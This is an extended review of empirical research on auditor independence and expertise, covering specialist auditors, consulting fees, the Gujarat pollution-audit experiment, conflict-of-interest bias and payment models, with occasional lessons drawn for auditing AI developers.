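Matching drops companies that have no close counterpart, and a smaller sample makes a real effect harder to detect. Minutti-Meza checked for this by drawing random samples as small as the matched ones. The specialist effect on accruals and revenue remained in these samples, so the smaller sample size can't explain why it vanished after matching. The effect on going-concern opinions depended on sample size, which makes the matched result for those opinions less convincing.

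Results can also depend on how the researcher matches companies. Minutti-Meza, with Lawrence and Zhang, had earlier used matching to argue that the largest audit firms might also appear better because of their clients. *Do Client Characteristics Really Drive the Big N Audit Quality Effect?* questions that finding, on the grounds that matching is sensitive to design choices and that the measures of audit quality may be poor. In the specialist study, Minutti-Meza tried several ways of matching and got nearly the same answer each time, except in one going-concern test for city specialists, where matching on market value produced a significant difference but matching on total assets did not.

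Minutti-Meza's matched comparison gave much the same result in industries with volatile profits or high accruals as elsewhere. This counts against the idea that expertise matters only where the accounting is hard, an effect that an average over all industries could hide, though volatility and accruals are only rough stand-ins for complexity. Francis and Gunn (2014) make the case for looking at complexity, and show that profits in industries with complex accounting are less persistent and harder to forecast.

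The quality measures are a more serious limitation. If the standard accruals model misses most small manipulations, specialists could be preventing some that matching would not reveal. But the early positive findings relied on the same insensitive measures, so the matching results are better evidence about those findings than about whether expertise helps.

### Disagreement over which firms are specialists

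Even if the quality measures were good, the studies might misidentify the specialists. *The validity of auditor industry specialization measures* (Audousset-Coulier, Jeny and Jiang, 2016) compared 30 ways of identifying specialists and found that they often picked out different firms. The choice of measure alone changed the conclusions about both fees and audit quality. *Who are industry specialist auditors?*, a summary of the research from Jeny's business school, gives the sample as 35,288 observations from 2000 to 2010.

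An earlier draft, *A re-examination of the effect of industry specialization on audit fees* (2013), shows that three of the world's four largest audit firms could each be called the leading specialist in the American chemicals industry in 2004, depending on how market share was measured. PricewaterhouseCoopers had the largest share by audit fees, Deloitte by clients' assets or sales, and Ernst & Young by number of clients. The average correlation between measures of market share and measures of portfolio share was also below 0.2.

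The draft tested 35 measures of specialization on audit fees. Specialists charged significantly more under 11 of them and significantly less under two, and the other 22 showed no significant difference. Every measure that calculated market share from audit fees showed a premium. The draft explains this by saying that fees capture the effort an audit requires, but part of the result is close to automatic, because a firm that charges high fees will have a larger share of the industry's fees and so is more likely to count as a specialist.

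Specialists with many clients, by contrast, tended to charge less. Audousset-Coulier and colleagues think these firms save money by doing similar audits repeatedly. This efficiency may well be a kind of expertise, but because it lowers fees, researchers who treat high fees as a sign of skill would miss it.

### Experience and the individual auditor

Gaver and Utke (2019) found that "seasoned" specialists, which had led their market for some time, did better audits than newer ones. A firm that became the market leader last year may not have learned much yet. This difference would explain why studies that lump the two groups together get mixed results.

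Eshleman and Guo (2020), in *Do seasoned industry specialists provide higher audit quality?*, repeated the analysis and found a flaw. The accruals model's prediction errors average zero in each industry because positive and negative errors cancel out. But researchers use the size of the errors and ignore their sign, and the average size is much larger in some industries than in others. An auditor whose specialist clients are mostly in predictable industries will therefore appear to do good audits, whatever their actual quality. When Eshleman and Guo compared companies only with others in the same industry, the advantage of seasoned specialists disappeared. They also found that the results for specialists in general depended heavily on the definition of a specialist.

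Stronger evidence for expertise comes from Taiwan, where two individual auditors must sign each audit report alongside the firm. Chin and Chi (2009), in *Reducing Restatements with Increased Industry Expertise*, could therefore measure the specialisation of individual auditors as well as firms. Companies were less likely to restate their accounts if a signing auditor was an industry specialist, whether or not the firm was one too. There was no evidence of a benefit when only the firm was a specialist, but the firm's expertise did help when the lead auditor was also a specialist.

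The benefit came from the lead auditor's expertise, not the second signatory's. Having an expert co-sign the report, or having experts elsewhere in the firm, doesn't seem to make up for a lead auditor who lacks the knowledge. This matters for audit teams in which a generalist leads and experts advise. Perhaps the lead auditor has to know enough to ask the experts the right questions and recognise which answers matter. Chin and Chi didn't test that explanation. They also didn't study technical advisers, such as valuation or software experts, who might be more useful to a generalist than a second accountant is.

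Restatements are also a better outcome to study than accruals, since they are actual errors. But Chin and Chi's study is observational, and expert auditors may get the better-run clients, just as specialist firms do. A single study of one country's auditors is also weak evidence for a general rule.

### Market share and skill

Experiments avoid the problem of different clients, because every auditor can work on the same case. Minutti-Meza reviews several in which industry knowledge helped auditors to detect errors more accurately, assess risks better and choose more suitable tests. One of them, by Owhoso, Messier and Lynch, studied industry-specialised teams through successive stages of review. The archival studies test the effect of a firm's market share in an industry rather than its auditors' knowledge, so both sets of results can be right if market share is a poor guide to knowledge.

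Market share is probably a poor measure of how well an audit firm knows an industry. A firm can learn about an industry by training its staff, auditing private companies that don't appear in the data, hiring people from the industry, or consulting for it. A firm that does a lot of this may know more than the market leader. A firm can also become the market leader by winning one very large client.

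The usual definitions also create a weak contrast between specialists and non-specialists. When only the market leader counts as a specialist, the other three Big Four firms count as non-specialists in that industry, even if each audits dozens of companies in it. Finding no difference between the first and second largest auditors of chemical companies is little evidence of how well a firm that had never audited one would do. So the archival evidence neither supports nor rules out a gap as large as the one in the worked example above, where the consulting specialist found 70% of serious problems and the generalist 35%.

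Anyone choosing an auditor can learn much more from asking who will lead the work and what that person has done before than from the firm's long client list in the industry or its high fees. A regulator that wanted to license specialist auditors would have the same reason to test people's skills directly.

Specialists' skill may also help less when they depend on the client. *Does Auditor Tenure Improve Audit Quality?* found that specialists did better than non-specialists in long-running audits, as measured by accruals, but that this advantage shrank as the auditor depended more on the client's fees. The finding has the same weaknesses as other accruals research, though it fits the theory. Lim and Tan (2008) looked for a similar pattern among specialists who also sold consulting to their audit clients.

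## Does selling consulting to an audit client weaken the audit? Evidence from company accounts

Most studies of listed companies find that audits are about as good when the client buys a lot of consulting from its auditor as when it buys little. But audits seem to suffer when the auditor hopes to sell the client more consulting later, and when non-audit services bring in a large share of a local office's fees. Investors tend to trust a company's reported profits less when its auditor earns a lot from other work, even when researchers find nothing wrong with the audit.

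### The first fee disclosures

In early 2001, American companies had to start publishing what they paid their auditors for audits and for other services. In *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management*, Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) used these disclosures to look for signs that managers were manipulating profits, such as unusually large discretionary accruals and profits that only just reached analysts' forecasts. If analysts expect a dollar per share and the honest figure is 99 cents, a manager has a reason to overstate profits by a cent per share.

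Companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditor showed more of both signs, while companies that paid higher audit fees showed fewer. *The Relation Between Auditor's Fees*, the working-paper version by Johnson, Nelson and Frankel (2002), covered filings made between 5 February and 15 June 2001. It found no link between non-audit services and meeting other profit targets, so the original evidence was mixed.

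Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003), in *Do nonaudit services compromise auditor independence?*, challenged these results. The standard accruals model makes larger errors for companies that are doing unusually well or badly. A fast-growing company might have large accruals because its customers haven't paid yet, and might also hire consultants to help it expand. A researcher who ignores this could mistake growth for manipulation and blame the consulting. When Ashbaugh and colleagues adjusted accruals for company performance, their results differed from those of Frankel and colleagues. They also found no significant link between fees and meeting analysts' forecasts. They concluded that the earlier findings depended on research design, and that there was no systematic evidence of auditors giving up their independence.

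A weak link with accruals survived in some of their tests. Lim and Tan (2008) report in *Non-audit service fees and audit quality* that the link appeared only among companies whose accruals made profits look smaller. An auditor that tolerates understated profits may still be failing, since managers can hold back profit to report in a bad year. But the pattern could also mean that the auditor was cautious, and understating profits isn't the kind of manipulation that most worries investors.

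The two sides also disagreed about how to measure fees. Frankel and colleagues mainly used the share of a client's total fees that went to non-audit services. A client that pays $100,000 for its audit and $100,000 for consulting has the same ratio, 50%, as one that pays $10 million for each, but the auditor has far more to lose from offending the second. Ghosh et al. (2009) argue that the auditor's incentives depend on how much of its total revenue comes from the client, and that the public debate has focused on the wrong number. This fits the reporting condition described earlier, in which the temptation to stay silent grows with the profit at risk, so a high ratio at a small client may pose little threat to a large firm's independence.

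### Warnings about failing companies

DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, studied going-concern opinions, the public warnings that a client may not survive. They found that auditors were no less likely to give these warnings to clients that paid them more for other services. They found no link with audit fees or total fees either. The result held for unexpectedly high fees and when they allowed for fees and audit opinions possibly influencing each other. One explanation is that the fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighs the temptation to please a client.

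Geiger and Rama's 2003 study of struggling manufacturers, *Audit fees, nonaudit fees, and auditor reporting on stressed companies*, also found no link between non-audit fees and warnings. Later results vary by country and period. Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange review many of them in *The Effect of Non-Audit Fees and Industry Specialization*. In the United States, Blay and Geiger found fewer warnings at clients with high non-audit fees in 2004–2006, but Read found no such pattern among companies that went bankrupt in 2002–2013. Two British studies found fewer warnings at such clients, while another found no overall effect after adjusting for characteristics of the client's audit committee, the directors who oversee the auditor. A German study found no effect.

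Geiger and colleagues then studied 1,791 Australian companies from 2004 to 2013, nearly all of them in financial trouble. Auditors gave fewer warnings to clients that paid more for non-audit services, but they chose more accurately which clients to warn. Among these clients, they warned fewer companies that survived and missed fewer that failed.

In a made-up example, ten of 100 struggling companies will fail. One auditor warns about 20 companies, including eight that will fail, so it raises 12 false alarms and misses two failures. Another warns about only 12, including nine that will fail, so it raises three false alarms and misses one failure. The second auditor gives fewer warnings and makes four mistakes instead of 14. If consulting had taught it which companies would survive, researchers who only counted warnings would wrongly conclude that consulting had compromised it.

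Geiger and colleagues say their findings support both regulators' worry that consulting leads to fewer warnings and the profession's claim that it improves auditors' judgement. The accuracy result is more informative, because a warning is useful only if it separates companies that will fail from those that won't. It also weakens the earlier studies that counted warnings, whichever side they seemed to support. But healthier companies may buy more consulting and also be easier to judge, so the result doesn't prove that auditors learned anything from the consulting work.

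### Which services the auditor sells

"Non-audit services" range from filing a tax return to designing the accounting system that the auditor will later check. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements*, could separate these services because they had detailed fee records for 1995 to 2000. They compared companies that later restated their accounts with similar companies that didn't. *Study: Tax Work Doesn't Compromise Auditor Objectivity* gives the sample as 382 restating companies and 443 matched ones.

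Companies that restated their accounts had not bought more of the major kinds of consulting service from their auditors than other companies had, which is evidence against the idea that consulting weakens audits. Companies that bought tax services from their auditor were less likely to restate. Lim and Tan report that the only services linked to a higher likelihood of restatement were a group of unspecified services, which made up just 4.6% of total fees.

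The tax result might reflect knowledge spillover. An auditor that prepares a company's tax return works through many of the figures it must also check in the audit, so it may catch errors before the company publishes its accounts. But it might instead be that well-organised companies are both more likely to buy tax advice from their auditor and less likely to make mistakes.

Restatements are a particularly weak test of whether auditors can safely check their own work. If an auditor designed a client's accounting system and the system has a flaw, the auditor may overlook it every year. The client then never restates its accounts, and the audit is counted as a good one. A lack of extra restatements is therefore better evidence that auditors can safely give tax advice than that they can safely audit systems they designed. The services an AI auditor would most naturally sell, such as building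 a misuse monitor, are more like systems design than tax work.

Bell, Causholli and Knechel (2015), in *Audit Firm Tenure, Non-Audit Services, and Internal Assessments of Audit Quality*, used internal assessments of audits instead of relying on clients' accounts. On average, they found no link between non-audit fees and audit quality. But higher fees went with better audits of companies registered with the American securities regulator, the SEC, and with worse audits of privately held companies. The reporting condition would predict this difference if auditors of public companies face a bigger risk of exposure and larger penalties. The results suggest that consulting is safer when someone outside is likely to notice a bad audit.

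### Do specialists handle the conflict better?

An average effect close to zero could also hide a difference between specialist auditors and others. Lim and Tan thought specialists might have more reputation to protect and more to fear from lawsuits, and expected them to make better use of what they learned as consultants. If so, consulting might improve a specialist's audits and damage a non-specialist's.

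Lim and Tan tested this on non-financial American companies audited by the Big Five accounting firms in 2000 and 2001. They left out 2002 because of Arthur Andersen's collapse and the new restrictions on consulting. They counted an auditor as a specialist in an industry if its clients had the largest share of that industry's sales. They then tested whether higher fees affected specialists' clients differently, measuring fees in three ways: the amount of non-audit fees, the client's rank among the accounting firm's clients by non-audit fees, and total fees.

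| Test | Company-years | Results as fees rose |
|---|---|---|
| Going-concern warnings to struggling companies | 1,692 | Specialists gave more warnings; other auditors showed no clear change |
| Discretionary accruals | 4,943 | No difference between specialists and others |
| Just meeting analysts' forecasts | 3,498 | No difference between specialists and others |
| Missing forecasts by two cents or less | 3,498 | Non-specialists' clients did this less often; specialists' clients showed no clear change |
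| Share-price reaction to surprising profits | 2,935 | Stronger for specialists' clients, weaker for others |

A company that misses its forecast by a cent probably could have stretched its profits to meet it but didn't, perhaps because its auditor objected. Non-special​ists' clients had fewer of these narrow misses as fees rose, which suggests that their auditors became more lenient.

The going-concern result is the most relevant to reporting, but the effect isn't huge. Lim and Tan's coefficients imply that, when a struggling client has a specialist auditor, doubling its non-audit fees would raise the odds of a warning by about a fifth, taking a 7% chance to a little over 8%. Lim and Tan report a much larger increase, from 7% to between 10% and 24%, for a one-standard-deviation rise in the variable that combines fees with specialisation. That variable is zero for every client of a non-specialist,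 so much of its variation comes from whether the auditor is a specialist rather than how much consulting it sold.

The result also rests on few cases. Only 120 of the 1,692 observations involved a first-time warning, and specialists audited about a quarter of the sample, so they probably gave a few dozen of those warnings. When Lim and Tan analysed each year separately, the difference between specialists and others was significant only for total fees. The result for narrow misses appeared in 2001 but not in 2000. When they counted any firm with at least 24% of an industry as a specialist, the results for both warnings and narrow misses held for only one of the three fee measures. Small samples may explain the yearly results, but a robust effect should depend less on the definition of a specialist.

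Lim and Tan ruled out company size as an explanation for the pattern. Large companies pay higher fees and might prefer specialists, but the pattern disappeared when Lim and Tan replaced fees with company size. Specialists' clients could still differ in other ways, such as having more capable finance staff.

Other studies haven't found the same advantage. Chung and Kallapur found in 2003 that specialisation didn't change the link between fees and accruals. In Australia, Geiger and colleagues found little sign that specialists gave more warnings than other auditors as non-audit fees rose, or that their warnings were more accurate. Australia has different rules and more small audit firms, so their study isn't a direct replication, but it makes a general rule less likely.

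Market share is also a poor measure of skill, as the previous section explained. The better behavior Lim and Tan found may come from market leadership rather than expertise, perhaps because market leaders have more clients to lose. They acknowledge that their results could reflect greater independence, better use of consulting knowledge, or both. This matters for policy because an auditor kept honest by its reputation in a large market might behave very differently in a small one. Their study is a reason to take the expertise argument seriously, but its evidence is too fragile to justify exempting specialist AI auditors from independence rules.

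### Consulting that the auditor hopes to sell

Studies that use current fees may measure the wrong temptation, because the reporting condition depends on future profits. A client that has bought the same tax advice for ten years may tempt the auditor less than one that has bought almost nothing but is about to spend millions on a new computer system.

Causholli, Chambers and Payne (2014), in *Future Non-audit Service Fees and Audit Quality*, tested whether selling other services to audit clients weakens the audit. They used data from before the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, when audit partners were under pressure to sell such services, and looked at clients that bought relatively few of them at the time but more later. *Does selling non-audit services impair auditor independence?* (2015), a shorter account for practitioners, describes strong evidence that audit quality suffered when clients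 were willing to buy more services later.

This could explain why so many studies found no effect. The studies would have classed these clients as low-risk because their current consulting fees were small, which would have put some of the most compromised audits in the comparison group.

Causholli and colleagues could observe only what clients later bought, not what auditors had hoped to sell. A client might have rewarded a lenient auditor with a contract, which would also be a serious problem. Or a company's rapid growth might have made its accounts harder to audit and later led it to hire consultants, in which case the hope of a contract may have had no effect on the audit.

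If auditors do respond to the prospect of future sales, a cap on current consulting fees won't be enough. An auditor could stay under the cap this year and be lenient in the hope of a large contract later, so a rule would also have to cover some period after the audit ends. Causholli and colleagues suggest that regulators consider the client relationship over several years and look at how audit firms pay their partners. A partner whose bonus depends on selling consulting has a personal reason to avoid a dispute with the client, even if the contract would make little difference to the firm.

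### When consulting distracts the auditors

Consulting can also make an audit worse without making anyone less honest. If consulting earns more than auditing, an office may give its consulting projects the best staff and most of its managers' attention. The auditors then miss problems that they would have reported.

*The distraction effect of non-audit services on audit quality* (Beardsley, Imdieke and Omer, 2021) compared the total non-audit fees that each audit office received from its audit clients with how often those clients restated their accounts. Offices that relied more on non-audit services had more restatements, even after the researchers adjusted for what each client had bought. The pattern also held among clients that had bought very little, whose own consulting fees gave the auditor little reason to be lenient.

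*Quality suffers for audit offices that emphasize non-audit services, study shows* (Roddel, 2020) describes a study of 29,502 observations from 2005 to 2015. Audit quality seemed to drop once non-audit services made up about a quarter of an office's fees from its audit clients. This is a useful warning level, but it's an estimate from one sample and one outcome, so an office at 24% isn't necessarily safe.

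In an earlier study, Beardsley, Lassila and Omer examined fees and misstatements at 561 audit offices from 2004 to 2013. Mendoza College of Business' *When fee-pressured audit offices focus on non-audit services, financial statements suffer* reports that when clients pushed audit fees down, offices put more emphasis on other services, which pay better, and audit quality could suffer. Some of the harm that researchers attribute to consulting may therefore begin with clients paying too little for audits. An office might also do poor audits for other reasons and turn to consulting because its audit business is failing.

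In the find-and-report formula, distraction lowers the chance of finding a problem, while bias mainly lowers the chance of reporting it. The risk of distraction complicates the case for using consulting firms as expert auditors. Their consultants may know a lot about the technology, but that knowledge doesn't help the audit if they spend the year on more profitable projects.

Bias towards a client and distraction from audit work need different remedies. To address bias, a regulator can stop auditors from advising the companies they audit. That rule may do nothing about distraction, because a firm can sell the same services to other auditors' clients and keep its best people just as busy. To prevent distraction, a firm could reserve experienced staff for audits and stop tying audit partners' pay to consulting sales, or a regulator could limit how much of an office's income comes from consulting.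 Beardsley, Imdieke and Omer measured only fees from audit clients, so their results don't show whether consulting for other companies is equally distracting.

### What investors and lenders think

Investors can doubt an auditor's independence even if the audit is good. Frankel and colleagues found that share prices tended to do worse on the day companies disclosed their fees if non-audit fees were larger than expected. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices* reports that the researchers considered this only "modest evidence" that investors wanted compensation for the extra risk. Ashbaugh and colleagues also got different results for the market reaction, so the evidence from first-day price movements is inconclusive.

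Studies of how investors respond to later profit announcements are more consistent. Lim and Tan cite two studies, by Krishnan, Sami and Zhang and by Francis and Ke, in which share prices responded less strongly to surprising profits at companies with higher non-audit fees. Lim and Tan found the same on average. But when they separated clients of specialist auditors from clients of non-specialists, higher fees went with a weaker response only among the non-specialists' clients. Among the specialists' clients, higher fees went with a stronger response, as if investors thought the extra work had improved the audit.

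The evidence for this split is not consistent across years or tests. The stronger response among specialists' clients appeared only in 2000, and the weaker response among other clients appeared only in 2001. When Lim and Tan also adjusted for audit fees, the difference between the two groups was no longer significant on their simplest measure, the amount of non-audit fees.

Shareholders have also shown their doubts when voting on auditors. American companies often ask shareholders to approve the choice of auditor, and almost all shareholders do. According to FIU Business, Raghunandan found that the share voting against the auditor in 2003 was higher at companies with higher non-audit fees. He separates tax work and audit-related work, such as reviewing internal controls, from other consulting because shareholders may see them differently.

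There is less evidence on lenders, but it points the same way. Brandon, Crabtree and Maher (2004) found that companies buying more non-audit services from their auditor tended to have lower bond ratings, which generally make borrowing more expensive.

Lim and Tan note that investors may be overreacting, or may have noticed a problem that researchers' measures are too crude to detect. Either way, investors' doubts lower the company's share price or make its loans more expensive. An AI developer that wants a report to reassure customers would have a similar problem if they saw its auditor as a business partner, even if the audit was excellent.

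### Why the studies can't settle the question

In *Are auditors compromised by nonaudit services?*, a 2006 review of about 40 years of research, Francis found no "smoking gun" connecting non-audit services to audit failures. He did find evidence that these services could make auditors appear less independent, and that share prices were lower at companies paying their auditors large non-audit fees. The later research on future sales and distraction is less reassuring because it found harm where earlier researchers hadn't looked, but it doesn't overturn the finding that current fees are a poor predictor of bad audits.

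None of these studies assigned consulting contracts at random. Companies choose their auditor and decide what else to buy from it, and their reasons may also affect their accounts, which can bias the results in either direction. Fast-growing companies may buy more consulting and also have unusual accruals, which makes consulting look harmful. But companies whose investors already distrust the managers tend to buy less consulting from their auditor, as noted earlier. That leaves the companies with the least to hide as the heavy buyers, which makes consulting look safer than it would be for companies in general.

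Even a reliable link between consulting and problems in the accounts wouldn't show that consulting caused the problems. The European Accounting Association describes a model in which the prospect of non-audit work gives auditors a reason to try harder. In that model, consulting and problems in the accounts can be positively correlated even though consulting has improved the audit. The model doesn't show that this happens often, but it means researchers need to know why a client bought the services.

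The studies also cover only services that auditors could legally sell at the time. Researchers using data from after 2002 can learn a lot about the effects of tax advice but very little about the effects of designing a client's financial systems, because American law no longer let auditors do that for listed audit clients. Even before 2002, professional rules and the threat of lawsuits discouraged some of the worst conflicts. A finding that permitted services did little harm under those protections is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if auditors could sell any service. Researchers can't randomly assign consulting contracts to real auditors, but they can approximate this in a laboratory.

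## Experiments on how auditors are chosen, paid and checked

Listed companies choose their own auditors, so their accounts can't show how the same auditor would behave if someone else had hired it. A large field experiment in India tested this with pollution audits. Auditors hid most violations when the factories they inspected hired them, but reported most violations when someone else chose, paid and checked them.

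### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat that could pollute heavily have had to send the state regulator an annual environmental audit. The factory hires a private auditor, who visits three times a year and measures pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases. On paper the rules were strict. Audit teams needed people with degrees in engineering, chemistry and biology, and the regulator recertified them every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its licence for a false report.

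The regulator, the factories and the auditors agreed that the reports were unreliable. A proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees (800 dollars), but factories paid about 24,000 on average, and some people said a report could be bought for 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 under the old rules and randomly chose the other 233 for a reform with four parts:

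- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

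Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some of the factories under the old rules, without warning the auditors.

The old system's results for airborne particles look invented. Auditors reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit and that 73% had readings between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found 59% of factories over the limit and only 19% in that range. A reading just under the limit takes no effort to make up and attracts less attention than a very low one.

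The table shows the results for all pollutants, based on Duflo and colleagues' regression estimates. The last row follows from the first two, assuming auditors never reported a violation that wasn't there.

| | Old system | Reform |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Share of violations that auditors reported | 35% | 86% |

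The last row shows audit quality as DeAngelo defines it. The reform cut false passes by about 80%. Auditors in the reformed group still put 39% of particle readings in the band just under the limit, while the colleges found 14% in that band.

The improvement came from independence rather than skill. Some audit firms worked under both systems simultaneously, and the same firm passed 18 percentage points fewer readings at factories in the reform than at factories that had hired it. More training would have done little for auditors who had already decided to pass a factory. They had no reason to pay for laboratory tests, so their lack of independence probably reduced detection as well as reporting.

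About six months after the last audits, factories in the reformed group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference, which drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

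Honest audits changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the cuts in pollution came from the worst polluters. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a factory was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% when it emitted ten times the limit.

### Which parts of the reform mattered

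The researchers introduced the reform as a package because they had too few factories to test each part separately. The experiment therefore can't show whether central payment would work if factories still chose their auditors, or whether random assignment would work if factories still paid them. Advocates of assigning AI auditors or pooling their fees can cite Gujarat as support for doing both along with repeat measurements, but not for either measure alone.

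Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If a central fund pays but the factory chooses the auditor, it can still look for a lenient one. If the fee is too low, even an assigned auditor can't afford the tests. If nobody checks the results, an auditor can keep the higher fee and still take a bribe.

Bonuses for accurate reporting began a year after the other reforms, which provides some evidence of their separate effect. Reported pollution in the reformed group had been falling, presumably because the factories were getting cleaner, but it rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. The start date of the bonuses wasn't randomized, so something else could have caused the increase. The bonuses weren't essential for raising reported pollution, since auditors in the reformed group were already reporting more pollution in the first year than those in the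 comparison group.

The evidence on repeat measurements is weaker. Auditors at factories under the old system hadn't expected any checks, but they reported more accurately if a college had recently checked another of their clients. This suggests that the risk of a check improves accuracy by itself, but Duflo and colleagues call the result tentative.

The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors. Duflo and colleagues estimate benefits of about $7,300 per factory against costs of $1,300, but they warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions.

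### Consulting in the same market

Gujarat's auditors also sell advice, such as help with installing pollution-control equipment. In 2010, 44% of factories under the old system hired an environmental consultant, and on average they paid more for it than for their audit. False passes fell by 80% under the reform, even though it still let audit firms sell advice. This doesn't show that an auditor can safely check its own advice, because random assignment would usually have sent auditors to factories they hadn't advised.

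*What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared 17 auditors working under the old system. Fifteen of them reported, on average, less pollution than the colleges found, and the worst auditor's readings were too low by an average of 1.5 standard deviations. But a few auditors were fairly accurate, and these seemed to earn more from both audits and consulting. Their clients also faced fewer costly penalties. The researchers think cleaner factories hired honest auditors to show the regulator that they had nothing to hide.

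If that's right, consulting income can reward honesty, at least when the regulator knows which auditors to trust. But with only 17 auditors, most of the differences in pay are not statistically significant. The chance to earn more by being honest also wasn't enough to make most auditors honest.

### Bias that auditors don't notice

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. The reporting condition described earlier does not capture this, because an auditor who writes down a number without measuring anything knows that he is doing so.

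*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether auditors' judgments depend on who hires them. The participants were 139 professional auditors from one of the Big Four firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five accounting cases in which the rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company in the case had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

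The difference is modest, but only a line in the instructions varied, and no real client or fee was involved. The auditors also had good reason to be careful, as they had recently come from Arthur Andersen and had just signed a consent form with "Auditor independence and bias" in its title. The result shows that auditors can draw different conclusions from the same evidence depending on who they think they work for. It can't show which group judged better, because the cases had no right answer.

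Two more experiments used paid volunteers instead of auditors. In the first, a buyer and a seller negotiated over a fictional company, and each had an adviser. After advising their clients, the advisers privately gave the researchers their own estimates of the company's value. They earned a bonus if they came close to the estimate of a panel of professors, which was $14 million, so they had a financial reason to set aside their client's point of view. But the sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers estimated $9.8 million.

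The advisers knew that their role had affected them but badly underestimated how much. Buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the panel's. In the second experiment, 57% of advisers bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the panel's, but only 25% were that close.

The researchers also varied how the advisers were paid. Some got a fixed fee, some got a share of the client's gains, and some could hope for future work from the client. This made no significant difference to the private estimates, so even advisers with nothing to gain leaned towards their client. The prospect of future work did affect what advisers told the client. Advisers with that prospect were less likely than the others to simply endorse the client's valuation, but two-thirds of the changes they suggested made it more extreme.

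Moore and colleagues conclude that removing partisan ties may be the only way to remove the conflict, because penalties can't deter a bias that people don't know they have. This goes further than the evidence, since an experiment with only 56 advisers across six conditions could easily have missed an effect of pay. The advisers' job was also to help one side get a good price, which isn't an auditor's job. Their position was closer to that of a firm that has to audit a developer's safety controls after spending a year helping the developer defend them.

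The volunteers also did not face lawsuits or the loss of a licence. In Gujarat, where auditors had real money at stake, new incentives removed most of the false reporting, so most of it was probably deliberate. Unconscious bias is likely to matter more when the auditor makes a judgement instead of reading a meter.

### Who hires and who pays

If auditors lean towards whoever hires them, one remedy is to let the people who rely on the audit do the hiring. Mayhew and Pike (2004), in *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, tested this in laboratory markets where they could observe every breach of independence. Auditors committed fewer breaches when investors rather than managers had the power to hire and fire them. Outside the laboratory, thousands of shareholders would have to agree on an auditor, and they may know very little about the candidates.

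Credit ratings provide a test with real money. A rating agency judges how likely a bond's issuer is to repay it, and either the issuer or the investors who use the rating can pay the agency. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P's switch.

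When investors paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P switched to charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds where S&P had more reason to please the issuer, because it could expect higher fees or because the bond was riskier. If S&P had become more optimistic or learned more about companies in general, its ratings should have risen for other bonds too.

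This is good evidence that payment affects independence, but it doesn't show which ratings were more accurate. Investors also have an interest in the rating, since someone who owns a bond may want a high one and someone hoping to buy it cheaply may want a low one. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants' ratings favoured the position of the investor paying them. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who were presumably harder to fool. An AI auditor paid by an insurer or a large customer might favour that payer in the same way.

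### When customers can go elsewhere

In New York's vehicle emissions tests, auditors compete for customers who want to pass. Private garages do the testing and the state fixes the price, so a garage can't attract drivers by charging less, but it can by being lenient. That can also bring in future repair work, which is worth far more than the test. A driver whose car fails is 11% less likely to come back the next year.

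*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 facilities. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles of a facility raised a car's chance of passing by slightly less than 0.1 percentage points. About 7% of cars fail, so roughly one in 100 failing cars would pass instead.

Two comparisons suggest that competition for customers was the cause, not something else about busy areas. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, didn't become more lenient when there were more garages nearby. The effect was also limited to cars built before 2001, for which the rules left more room for cheating. Those cars could take the test with two of their self-checks incomplete, while newer cars could have only one, which made it harder for a mechanic to hide a fault by erasing the car's fault codes.

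New garages responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones. The new garages had few regular customers and couldn't offer a lower price, so leniency was one of the few ways they could win business.

The effect in New York is small enough that a regulator might ignore it, but competition there was already intense. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, studied Chile, where the government decides how many firms can test vehicles in each area and about half the areas have only one firm. They followed more than 15 million inspections of older vehicles as new firms entered the market.

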